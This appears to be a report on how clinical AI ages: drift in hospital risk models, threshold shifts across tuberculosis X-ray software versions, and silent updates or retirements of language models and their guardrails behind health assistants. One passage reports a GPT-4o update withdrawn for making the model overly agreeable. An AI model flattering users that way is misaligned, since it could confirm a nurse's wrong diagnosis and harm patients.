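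Calibration can also fail when the patients seem not to have changed. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a frozen model on 152 later patients who did not differ significantly from the original 928 in the outcome or in any of the model's six inputs. The AUROC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58 and the model overstated risk on average. The model may have been overfitted to its training patients, in which case it was miscalibrated from the start. Comparing only the inputs would not have revealed the problem.

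*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) analyses the stored records of four AI systems that staff were using at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of the study.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC from month 6 | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
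| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of the ward and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. Someone who tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The imaging system's AUROC, by contrast, fell early and by the largest amount.

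These systems aged faster than the heart-surgery models, perhaps because of problems that don't appear in tidy records. Kopanitsa found that loss of calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. On the wards, for instance, recent vital signs were increasingly missing and laboratory results were still pending when the model ran. Even a poor clinic could count blank fields, since this requires no diagnoses and little money.

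The study covers four systems at one organisation and cannot show that missing data caused the decline. The ward and sepsis systems also prompted staff to act, so some of their apparent errors could be correct warnings of harm that staff then prevented. But the outcome rates stayed nearly flat, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Models that barely changed

Some frozen models perform almost as well on later data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten models built on a 2022 health survey on all 430,755 people who answered in 2023. None lost more than 0.0016 of AUROC. The developers had set the thresholds to catch 85% of cases, and a year later the models caught between 85.5% and 86.2%. But a year is short, and a survey is an easier test than a hospital, which can change its equipment or the way its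 staff record data.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, also found that model performance remained stable on hospital records, including through the pandemic. They built separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, using some 370,000 cases, and tested them on records up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between any two years for any model. At the community hospital, for example, the kidney model scored 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021. Net benefit, which credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, did not change significantly either.

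The sepsis model's alert rate did rise at the community hospital, from 119 per 1,000 cases in 2018 to 172 in 2021, although about 17 per 1,000 had sepsis in both years. The rise began before COVID-19, and the team thinks it probably happened because patients' records contained more observations each year. Alert rates stayed flat at the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre.

Most of the paper's authors work for Dedalus, a hospital software company. They describe the models as stable, which is fair by their measures, but a ward with two nurses would notice having to check 53 more patients per 1,000.

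The kidney model was also the only one whose calibration stayed steady. The team suspects this is because laboratory values define kidney injury, whereas the sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge. Coding habits change more easily than laboratory criteria.

### Sudden failures

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. The old system stored heart rate under item number 211, and the new one stored it under 220045. A model trained on the old numbers would treat a patient's heart rate as missing from the new records, along with the patient's other vital signs and laboratory results.

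Nestor and colleagues replayed 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012 to measure the effect. When they used the raw item numbers, the random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29, about sixteen times what XGBoost lost over 27 months in the UK. Its AUROC for predicting long stays fell by 0.10. The model did worse because it had lost most of its information, not because patients had become harder to diagnose, and it would still have produced a risk score for everyone.

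New equipment can do similar damage, as when the mammography software update tripled recalls. The COVID-19 pandemic had uneven effects. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave because their pattern had changed. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a report that alerts there had more than doubled, but the two hospitals they studied had no such surge.

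A model can also fail suddenly when staff start using it on different people. Davis and colleagues describe a suicide-risk model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who would have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136, because the hospital had begun running the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was still only 22, so the model had barely worsened for them, although the overall figure alone would have suggested a severe decline.

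An annual check is poor protection against failures like these, because a new record system could leave a model short of data for eleven months before anyone looked. The 2017 kidney study by Davis and colleagues recommends updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, rather than only on a fixed schedule. A clinic with little staff time would probably benefit most from rechecking a model in the week after something changes.

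### What repairs achieve

The simplest repair adjusts the model's intercept, which shifts all predictions uniformly to match a new prevalence. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used this repair on a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the heart's arteries in Kawasaki disease. These swellings occurred in 2.4% of patients in the Chinese city of Suzhou and 9.7% of those in Fuzhou. If nothing else differed, moving the model from Suzhou to Fuzhou would require multiplying every patient's predicted odds by about 4.4. Adjusting the intercept cannot correct predictions that are too extreme.

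Full recalibration also stretches or compresses the predictions, so it can correct the slope, but it needs more patients with known outcomes. If it applies the same increasing curve to every patient's prediction, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so it would not have helped the Boston model. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest recalibrating when only the predicted risks are off, and retraining when ranking or clinical usefulness has declined.

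Fitting a new model does not always work better than recalibrating an existing one. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* compared recalibrating an existing lung-disease model with fitting a new one on local patients alone. The new model had acceptable calibration slopes in all but one setting, though the estimates were about as uncertain as those from recalibration. Another method, which kept the older data but gave them less weight, did better on some measures but was less reliable in one region, possibly because there were too few patients there.

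Retraining also did little for most of the Boston models. The random forest's drop of 0.29 occurred even though Nestor and colleagues retrained it every year on all earlier records. Most models did not recover quickly because the earlier records were mostly in the old format. One type of neural network, designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

Having clinical experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 categories worked much better. Items 211 and 220045, for example, both counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, and logistic regression's from 0.13 to 0.01. Automatic grouping based on the items' names helped some models but not others. The expert grouping required people who knew what the measurements meant, and a clinic that depends on a distant supplier may have nobody who knows both its records and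 the model's inputs.

Scanner software updates call for another kind of repair. Rotalinti and colleagues report that after the mammography update, acceptable performance required new decision thresholds for the new software version, but no change to the AI model itself.

Researchers have also looked for ways to make updating easier. Healthcare in Europe's *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals* reports on a York University study of a model that predicts deaths at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. Two methods helped against data shifts: transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on other data, and continual learning, which keeps updating a model as records arrive. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) instead presents a method that aims to reduce retraining. The method uses older models and a small amount of current data to work out a range of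 plausible future models, then builds one meant to perform well across that range. In tests on suicide-risk records from two US health systems, with one set covering 2005 to 2021, it was more stable than the alternatives through a change of diagnosis codes and the pandemic.

Retraining a model on new records can make it worse, because those records include patients whom its warnings helped save. Belli (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess and at Mount Sinai in New York, in which retraining could make performance decline further. A new model trained while an older one is in use can have the same problem.

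Guan and colleagues warn that retraining a model on data from new patients may erase what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups, and the loss may not show in its average accuracy. A hospital that retrains a model therefore has to test the new version on old cases as well as recent ones.

### Replays outside rich countries

Replays on records from low- and middle-income countries are hard to find, and the clearest examples come from China, a middle-income country with large digital hospitals. Dong and colleagues describe a study of a national Chinese registry of heart bypass operations, in which a range of machine-learning models showed severe loss of calibration, both over time and between regions and hospitals. The UK models lost very little calibration in 27 months, but the Chinese findings suggest that this may not hold elsewhere.

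*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reviews another Chinese example, in which researchers tested a 20-input kidney-injury model at five other hospitals. It worked moderately well and improved when they refitted it on local patients. That study tested the model in new places, but a model that works well at other hospitals may still become less accurate over time.

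One reason for the shortage is that a replay needs several years of dated digital records that include both the model's inputs and what happened to each patient. A clinic that keeps only paper registers has nothing to run the model on. If nobody follows up with patients after they go home, the records lack outcomes. Published datasets may also hide dates to protect patients' privacy. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to learn the year of each stay in Boston.

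A clinic's first years of digital records may be misleading. At the German heart centre, recorded delirium became more common as staff made extensive efforts to recognise it, and the researchers discarded everything from before 2017 because they suspected mislabelling. They had enough later records to do this. A hospital that digitised three years ago may have only records like the ones they discarded, and people replaying a model on those records could mistake better record-keeping for a failing model.

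The speed at which models decline in Britain, Germany or the United States is therefore weak evidence about a district hospital where the power fails, laboratory supplies run out and staff change every few months. Kopanitsa's results suggest that models would decline faster in such a hospital, where missing and late data are common, but this is an inference from one large organisation. A clinic that stores each score with its date, the software version and any later test result could get better evidence by running its own replay in a few years.

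## Successive versions of tuberculosis software tested on the same X-rays

Tuberculosis researchers have run old and new versions of computer-aided detection (CAD) software on the same X-rays, so any difference in the scores comes from the software. Replays on old records do the reverse, keeping the model fixed while the patients change. Most of the X-rays in the tuberculosis studies come from countries where screening programmes rely on CAD, which makes the results more relevant to poor clinics than replays from Britain or Germany.

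### How CAD screening works

CAD software scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 or, in some products, from 0 to 1. A score above the programme's threshold leads to a sputum test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for screening staff, illustrates the choice of threshold with 15 people, three of whom have tuberculosis. With a threshold of 75, one person gets a test and two cases go undetected. With a threshold of 50, three people get tests and one case goes undetected. Finding all three cases takes a threshold of 35 and seven tests.

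The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. Many places have nobody trained to read X-rays, and trained readers often disagree, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. The expert panel judged the software about as accurate as human readers at finding tuberculosis, though it could not detect other lung diseases. The panel reviewed CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2, whose makers have since released newer versions. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation, which is conditional.

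CAD is now widely used. Sands (2026), in *A New Front Line*, reports that AI reads X-rays in over 22 countries' tuberculosis programmes supported by the Global Fund, an international health financier. The Global Fund spent more than $193 million on such screening between 2021 and 2025, according to its *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025). In Delhi's slums, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people in nine months, and the software flagged 10.9% of them. Laboratory tests confirmed 877 cases among those flagged, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the roughly 150,000 people who were not flagged had the disease.

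### Three versions and one threshold

A mobile health camp in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, X-rayed 9,912 people between May 2018 and May 2019. CAD4TB version 5 scored the images on the spot, and sputum tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people. Fehr and colleagues later ran the same images through versions 6 and 7.

| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
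| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Threshold that finds about 80% of confirmed cases | 40 | 47 | 20 |
| People above a threshold of 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Confirmed cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

All three versions ranked sick people above healthy ones about equally well, and chance could explain the small differences in AUROC. But nearly half of the people at the camp scored 40 or more on version 6, compared with only about one in ten on version 7. A senior radiologist who read the same images found 81% of the cases. To find a similar share with the software, staff would have needed a threshold of 40, 47 or 20, depending on the version.

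A hypothetical programme screens these 9,912 people, refers them on score alone and keeps its threshold at 40. With version 5, it runs about 2,680 sputum tests and finds 79 of the 99 cases. After the update to version 6, it runs about 4,550 tests and finds 88 cases, and the laboratory falls behind. After the update to version 7, it runs about 1,020 tests and finds 66 cases, 22 fewer than with version 6. With a threshold of 20, version 7 would have found 79. A manager who saw only that the number of tests had dropped, the backlog had cleared and the share of positive tests had risen from 1.9% to 6.5% would probably call the update a success.

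This is a reconstruction from stored images. Staff at the camp used version 5 with a threshold of 25, which they had chosen in a pilot, and also took sputum from anyone with symptoms. The symptom rule would have caught some of the people version 7 missed.

Only people who reported symptoms or scored at least 25 on version 5 gave a sputum sample, so the 99 cases leave out anyone with tuberculosis who had no symptoms and scored below 25. If there were any such people, version 5 would have missed them all at a threshold of 40, and its true miss rate was higher than 20.2%. Versions 6 and 7 might have caught some of them, so their true miss rates could be higher or lower than reported. The shift in scores is more certain because it covers everyone who had an X-ray.

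### What an old version costs

A programme could avoid the problem by refusing updates. In KwaZulu-Natal it would have lost little by doing so, because version 7 was barely better than version 6 at ranking people. Two studies with more confirmed cases found a clearer improvement.

In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. The AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.865. With both versions set to find 90% of cases, version 6 correctly ruled out about 54% of people without the disease and version 7 ruled out 65%. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) found a larger gain on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh,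 where the AUROC rose from 0.823 to 0.903. The AUROC of a rival product, qXR, rose from 0.872 in version 2 to 0.906 in version 3.

Qin and colleagues modelled a service that examines 20,000 adults, 19% of whom have tuberculosis. With CAD4TB set to find 90% of cases, staff using version 6 would send about 6,250 people without tuberculosis for tests, and staff using version 7 would send about 4,400. Staying on version 6 would therefore waste about 1,850 tests, which a clinic short of tests could use on people with lower scores.

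These results are compatible with those from the South African camp. With 99 cases, the uncertainty in each AUROC was about 0.05 either way, so the camp study could easily have missed an improvement of 0.03. When the researchers excluded people who had only a faint positive result, version 7 performed slightly better than version 6. The patients in Dhaka also all had symptoms, and most had been referred by private doctors, so their disease was probably easier to see than early disease in villagers attending a free check-up.

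The effect of upgrading without changing the threshold varied by product. In the Dhaka model, a service that kept CAD4TB's threshold at 60 would see sensitivity fall from 92% to 88%. It would run about 2,400 fewer tests and miss about 150 more people with tuberculosis. With qXR at a threshold of 50, sensitivity fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%, while the share of tests saved rose from 50.9% to 57.8%. A service using qXR would have benefited from upgrading without changing its threshold, but could not have known this beforehand.

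A third product had the opposite error, with the newer version giving higher scores. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested versions 3.1 and 3.9 on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At the old threshold, version 3.9 flagged 2,138 people instead of 1,568 and found 270 cases instead of 253, so each extra case took about 34 extra tests. Specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

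With the threshold reset to restore 90% sensitivity, the new version was no more accurate than the old one. Its AUROC was higher mostly because it performed better at thresholds too high for screening. Programmes therefore cannot assume that a version with a higher AUROC will be more accurate at the threshold they use.

| Source of X-rays | Software | AUROC | Threshold for equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
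| KwaZulu-Natal | CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 0.79 to 0.80 | 47 to 20 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 52 to 21 |
| Dhaka | CAD4TB 6 to 7 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 62 to 50 |
| Dhaka | qXR 2 to 3 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 61 to 60 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1 to 3.9 | 0.76 to 0.78 | 22 to 48 |

(The thresholds give a sensitivity of about 80% in KwaZulu-Natal and 90% elsewhere. Lunit's scores run from 0 to 1 and appear here multiplied by 100.)

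Staff would soon notice the Lunit error because the laboratory would receive over a third more samples. The CAD4TB error is harder to notice because it reduces the workload and the missed cases never enter the programme's records.

### Routine maintenance in Manila

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) screened 14,739 people for tuberculosis between October 2022 and October 2023 in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of residents live in extreme poverty. Its staff adjusted the detection software's threshold twice during that time. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* gives the figures on which each change was based.

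The team was introducing CAD4TB version 7, and CAD experts had advised that it would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. The team first ran 641 stored X-rays through the software and ranked them by score. The project's radiologists had referred 224 of the people X-rayed for tests, and the 224th-highest score was 27. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases. Laboratory capacity also limited referrals to 30 a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, or about 35% of them.

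| Threshold | Period | People screened | Referred because of score | Positive among those tested | Cases per 100 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | First two weeks | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 28 | November 2022 to July 2023 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| 32 | July to October 2023 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2 |

(The three periods add up to 13,740 people, about 1,000 fewer than the paper's total.)

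The team based the first change on data from only 88 people. The software referred 33 of them, and the laboratory's limit would have allowed 30 or 31. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the team mainly wanted to protect the laboratory, and a small adjustment carried little risk.

The second change was based on eight months of results. Among people who scored between 28 and 31, staff ran 473 tests and found seven cases. The team calculated that a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed those seven of the 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (25.9%).

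After the threshold rose to 32, the yield (cases found per 100 people screened) fell from 4.9 to 4.2, a drop of about a seventh. By the team's estimate, the higher threshold should have reduced the number of cases found by only about 2%, so something else probably contributed. The van may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis, or the drop may be partly chance. A deteriorating X-ray machine that caused the software to miss some cases could also have produced the same figures. These explanations cannot be told apart from the referral rate and yield, because staff did not routinely test people below the threshold unless they had symptoms.

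The paper reports sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity within the same group of people, so the two figures must come from different groups. Both also depend on who was tested. One staff member wanted to test people below the threshold as well, then reconsidered: "but it uses resources, so maybe not."

A screening project in Uganda shows how much the estimated share of cases caught can depend on those untested people. *Performance of Universal and Stratified Computer-Aided Detection Thresholds* covers 52,835 people screened with qXR version 3. Staff used a very low threshold, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confirmed 382 cases above it. The project's records cannot show how many of the 43,886 people below it were sick, so the researchers had to assume a rate. If 0.1% were sick, the threshold missed 44 cases and caught about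 90% of the total. If 0.3% were, it caught only 74%.

The Manila project also had help that many programmes lack. An MSF radiologist and radiographer trained at the manufacturer's headquarters in the Netherlands, then spent three weeks teaching staff in Tondo. The project bought two extra Xpert machines and hired a technician for each. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that staff at the same project said in interviews that their new roles were hard at first and that they needed training and technical support.

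### Choosing a threshold locally

Stop TB Partnership's module tells programmes that no threshold carries over between products, versions or uses. It describes four ways to choose one:

- run a full local study;
- start with a provisional threshold and refine it in planned cycles during screening;
- adjust the threshold when results cause concern;
- "set and forget", which means taking a number from the manufacturer, the literature or past experience and keeping it.

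*Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted* (2021), a WHO toolkit, sets out a protocol for the full study. According to Codlin and colleagues, a programme first screens people without CAD and collects enough test results to compare thresholds. This is expensive where the disease is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points takes 100 confirmed cases, which means testing some 10,000 people at a prevalence of 1%. The Manila team considered the toolkit the most rigorous method but impractical for some programmes, so it developed its own approach.

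Even a good local study may not apply across the whole programme. Nzimande and colleagues found that the version 7 threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 on one type of X-ray machine to 39 on another. The second figure is based on only 17 cases, so the real range may be narrower. The threshold also differed by medical history, from 16 for people who had never had tuberculosis to 38 for people who had, probably because old scars raise the score. Programmes could set separate thresholds for different groups, but the benefit may be modest. In Uganda, adjusting for age and sex raised estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without any loss of specificity.

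According to the module, the right strategy depends on staff skills, time, data and the supply of tests. In practice this leaves the poorest programmes with "set and forget", which is reasonable only if the software stays the same too. Qin and colleagues write that suppliers roll out new versions automatically to users around the world. A programme that never rechecks its threshold but accepts automatic updates is in the same position as the imaginary programme in KwaZulu-Natal. If it cannot recheck the threshold, keeping the same software version would be safer, even if that wasted some tests.

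Programmes that keep their X-rays can use a cheaper check that needs no sputum tests. Staff can run a few hundred stored images through both versions and find the new threshold that refers the same share of people as the old one, much as the Manila team matched its software to its radiologists. At the South African camp, a threshold of 40 on version 5 referred 27% of people. A quarter of people scored 27 or more on version 7, so matching the referral rate would have given a threshold in the mid-20s. That is a little above the 20 needed for equal sensitivity, but far better than leaving it at 40. The method would fail if the new version ranked people less accurately than the old one, so it can't replace an occasional check against confirmed cases.

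*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) recommends a short local study in the population a programme screens, strict control over which version is running, and a new check after every substantial update. It also advises buyers to budget for hardware maintenance, software updates and training as well as the licence.

EATG's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) reports agreements by two global health organisations that reduce the price of software from DeepTek and Delft, the maker of CAD4TB, by up to 65% in 138 countries. Buyers pay an annual fee per X-ray device for unlimited use. This could also help with maintenance, since a programme that pays for each reading may have to pay again to rescore its old X-rays. But the fee does not cover the analyst or sputum tests needed for a local study.

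### What manufacturers disclose

A programme that knew which updates affected the scores could check only those. Some updates only speed up the software or change its interface, while others replace the underlying neural network, and the version number does not reliably distinguish them. qXR's thresholds barely changed from version 2 to 3, while CAD4TB's fell by more than half from version 6 to 7 in two of the three studies.

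Codlin and colleagues report that developers give little guidance on what has changed or how programmes should respond, and that users have so far discovered changes in accuracy only by investigating for themselves. They note that makers of laboratory tests release new versions rarely and usually rename them, as when Xpert became Xpert Ultra. CAD suppliers keep the same brand name, as suppliers of language models often do. Fehr and colleagues add that companies treat details of their training data as proprietary, which makes it harder for a programme to judge whether an update suits its patients.

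Companies could publish how scores shift between versions without revealing their training data, but a simple rule for adjusting thresholds would not be enough. In Dhaka, the CAD4TB threshold for 90% sensitivity fell by 12 points between versions 6 and 7. A programme in Lesotho that subtracted 12 from its old threshold of 52 would have set the new one at 40, when it needed about 21.

Qin and colleagues call for an independent centre that would quickly test each new version on X-rays from many regions. Nguyen and colleagues describe an existing platform run by FIND, a diagnostics non-profit, which tests CAD products on X-rays mainly from low- and middle-income countries. An independent centre could warn every user that an update had changed the scores. Programmes would still have to choose their own thresholds, because the centre could not know how many tests a particular laboratory can run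 or which X-ray machine a programme uses.

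## Tests of ageing language models and their guardrails

A tuberculosis programme can compare two versions of its CAD software by running the same X-rays through both. An assistant built on a language model is harder to check, because its parts go out of date separately and some can change while the model's name stays the same.

Suppose a charity runs an assistant that nurses in district clinics message with treatment questions. The charity's server sends each question to the model with two pages of instructions, which include a summary of the national malaria guideline. A filter screens the questions and answers, and a handover rule passes emergencies to a doctor on call.

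| Part | Why it goes out of date | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier changes or retires it | The supplier, though the charity can switch to another model |
| Knowledge cut-off (the date when the model's training text ends) | New drugs and guidelines appear afterwards | Whoever trains the next model |
| Written instructions | A new model may follow the same wording differently | The charity |
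| Guideline summary in the instructions | The health ministry revises the guideline | The charity, with a clinician's help |
| Filter | Nurses start writing in another language, or new kinds of misuse appear | The supplier or the charity |
| Handover rule | The doctor leaves or changes phone number | The charity |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, edited instructions and changed reference documents can alter a product's behaviour without a visible change to its code. A technician who checked only the code of the charity's app would miss these changes.

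Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* gives a rough idea of how many organisations face this problem. In October and November 2025, its researchers listed 258 health organisations and judged that just under half were using frontier models, a category that included large language models and other large general-purpose systems. Of the 73 with the strongest evidence of frontier use, 25 definitely worked in low- and middle-income countries, 34 did not, and the rest were unclear. The researchers searched only in English and relied on public claims, which were often vague, so they expect to have misclassified some.

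### Three ways to run a model

The charity could pin the model by using the full name of one dated release in its requests. The supplier would still run that release on its own servers, and the charity would expect it to behave the same way until the supplier retired it.

The charity could instead request the model by a general name, which the supplier points to whichever release it prefers at the time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model suppliers and seven companies that host other firms' models. They found that one such name, deepseek-chat, had covered ten successive releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine suppliers published a list showing which release each general name currently referred to.

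If a deployment calls a model by a general name rather than a dated version, it receives the provider's updates automatically, including both new faults and repairs. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model overly agreeable. Such a model would be more likely to confirm a wrong diagnosis when a nurse asked it to.

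Some developers let anyone download a model. A downloaded copy can work without an internet connection, and nobody can change or retire it remotely. But it receives no fixes unless someone installs them. If a charity's only engineer leaves, its copy will keep answering with the information and safeguards it had when she installed it.

Pinning protects a deployment less than it seems to, because it fixes only the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that a supplier can change its hidden instructions, its filters or how it routes requests without changing the model's name. None of the nine suppliers tied its content policy to a particular version, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one used in the published safety tests. The same model can also have different safeguards on different services. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters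 by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so a charity that switched between the two to save money would also change its guardrails.

### Freezing or updating

If the model stays the same, its test results stay valid. This matters because good tests take a lot of expert work. PATH's *Designing Trust* describes a test in Kenya for which the health non-profit and its partners collected 5,338 scenarios from 145 nurses, and 51 clinicians wrote answers. Three pairs of experts then graded 500 answers from language models. After an update, experts have to grade the model's answers again. Staff who use the same model every day also learn which questions it handles badly.

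An update can also break the software around a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of successive versions of Anthropic's Claude on programming tasks. Some versions returned errors or empty results when the task required structured data, and one wrote JavaScript when the instructions specified Python. If the charity's handover rule depends on a particular field in the model's output, a change like this could stop emergencies from reaching the doctor.

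A newer model may give much better advice. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 32,155 simulated conversations, each built around one recommendation from a clinical guideline. GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan advice tool AI Consult, followed the recommendation in 41.8% of them, while OpenAI's later model GPT-5 followed it in 63.2%. A clinic that kept GPT-4o for stability would miss this large improvement. However, GPT-5 was slightly worse than GPT-4o at identifying the recommendation behind a conversation (79.5% against 82.7%).

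A charity with a maintainer can pin the model, revise the guideline summary whenever the ministry changes the guideline, test the next release in the background, and switch when it chooses. Without a maintainer, a pinned model falls further behind every year. Using a general name instead can bring in an untested model overnight, but the assistant will probably keep working when the supplier retires a release.

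### When a pinned version is retired

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models in September 2025 and tried to retest them a year later. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available from the same service under the same name. The table shows what happened to the other three and to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Facchini added to the study in September 2026.

| Model | Time from release to withdrawal | What happened |
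|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9 months | The host Together AI withdrew it from its shared service on 14 May 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 18 months | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 months | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | Google began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 |

Facchini also read the policies and contracts of six firms. The firms promised between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, but they could edit the documents containing those promises. Facchini could check whether a supplier had kept to its notice period in two cases, and in both the supplier had not.

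A neglected deployment may keep sending requests to its model after the retirement date. If those requests fail, nurses notice on the first morning and have to manage without the assistant. If the supplier redirects them to another model, the assistant keeps working, but its old test results no longer apply. Google redirected requests this way, and Abraham and Bucknall report that the hosting company Groq also automatically moves requests for older model names to newer models.

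A model's retirement date can depend on who hosts it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A charity that runs an assistant on such a model needs the date for the service it pays for, but it may not know which service that is if a contractor built the assistant.

Even six months' notice may be too short for an organisation that has no tests ready. A programme run by Endless Health and The Agency Fund gives ten health organisations, most of them in Africa and India, $20,000 each and 120 days to build and run tests of their AI tools. At that pace, a charity starting from nothing with three months' notice would miss the deadline.

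Downloading avoids the deadline only for models small enough to run locally. DeepSeek-V3.1 can be downloaded, but it has 671 billion parameters and needs a large server, which the charity would still have to rent.

### Changed answers after an update

In an early study cited by Guan and colleagues, researchers asked GPT-4 questions from a radiology exam, then repeated them several months later. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

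Facchini reduced this problem by making 5,400 requests to each model in each round. The task was to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name, gender and university varied. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, the same dated release, given the same prompts, still favoured them, but the gap was about four-fifths of its original size. The overall pattern of bias had also changed significantly.

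This suggests that even a pinned model can change, but the evidence is incomplete. The 2025 round of the test did not record which version the supplier reported serving, so Facchini relies on the saved test code to show that both rounds used the same release. Facchini also cannot say whether the supplier changed its infrastructure, filters or default settings. Investment decisions differ greatly from medical ones, but a clinic's pinned model runs under the same kind of arrangement.

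A second, less certain case comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which describes an experiment on how grading by GPT-4o affects the preferences of other AI agents. In May 2026, eight runs with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o all found a strong effect. In June, eight runs with the same release and procedure found an effect of exactly zero. The paper argues that only an unannounced update can explain this. However, a small change, such as a different answer format, could also have produced the zeros by leaving the test unable to read the answers. Even a change of that kind could disable a handover rule in a clinic.

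When a supplier replaces a model, some old faults may carry over in a different form. Facchini found that newer models also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. In one, the bias affected whether founders received money rather than how much they received. A clinic that has learned to correct for one model's errors cannot assume that the same correction will suit the next.

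Small samples can hide changes in a language model's answers, just as they can hide a fall in a CAD program's sensitivity. If a model is right 80% of the time, a nurse who checks 50 answers will usually find between 70% and 90% of them correct. With 500 answers, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%, but the grading takes much longer.

### Advice that follows superseded guidelines

A language model can repeat outdated medical advice even if its training text includes the new advice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) explains that older information is more common on the internet than the latest findings, and that models can favour whatever is most common in their training data. When a health ministry changes a first-choice drug, years of web pages recommending the old one remain online.

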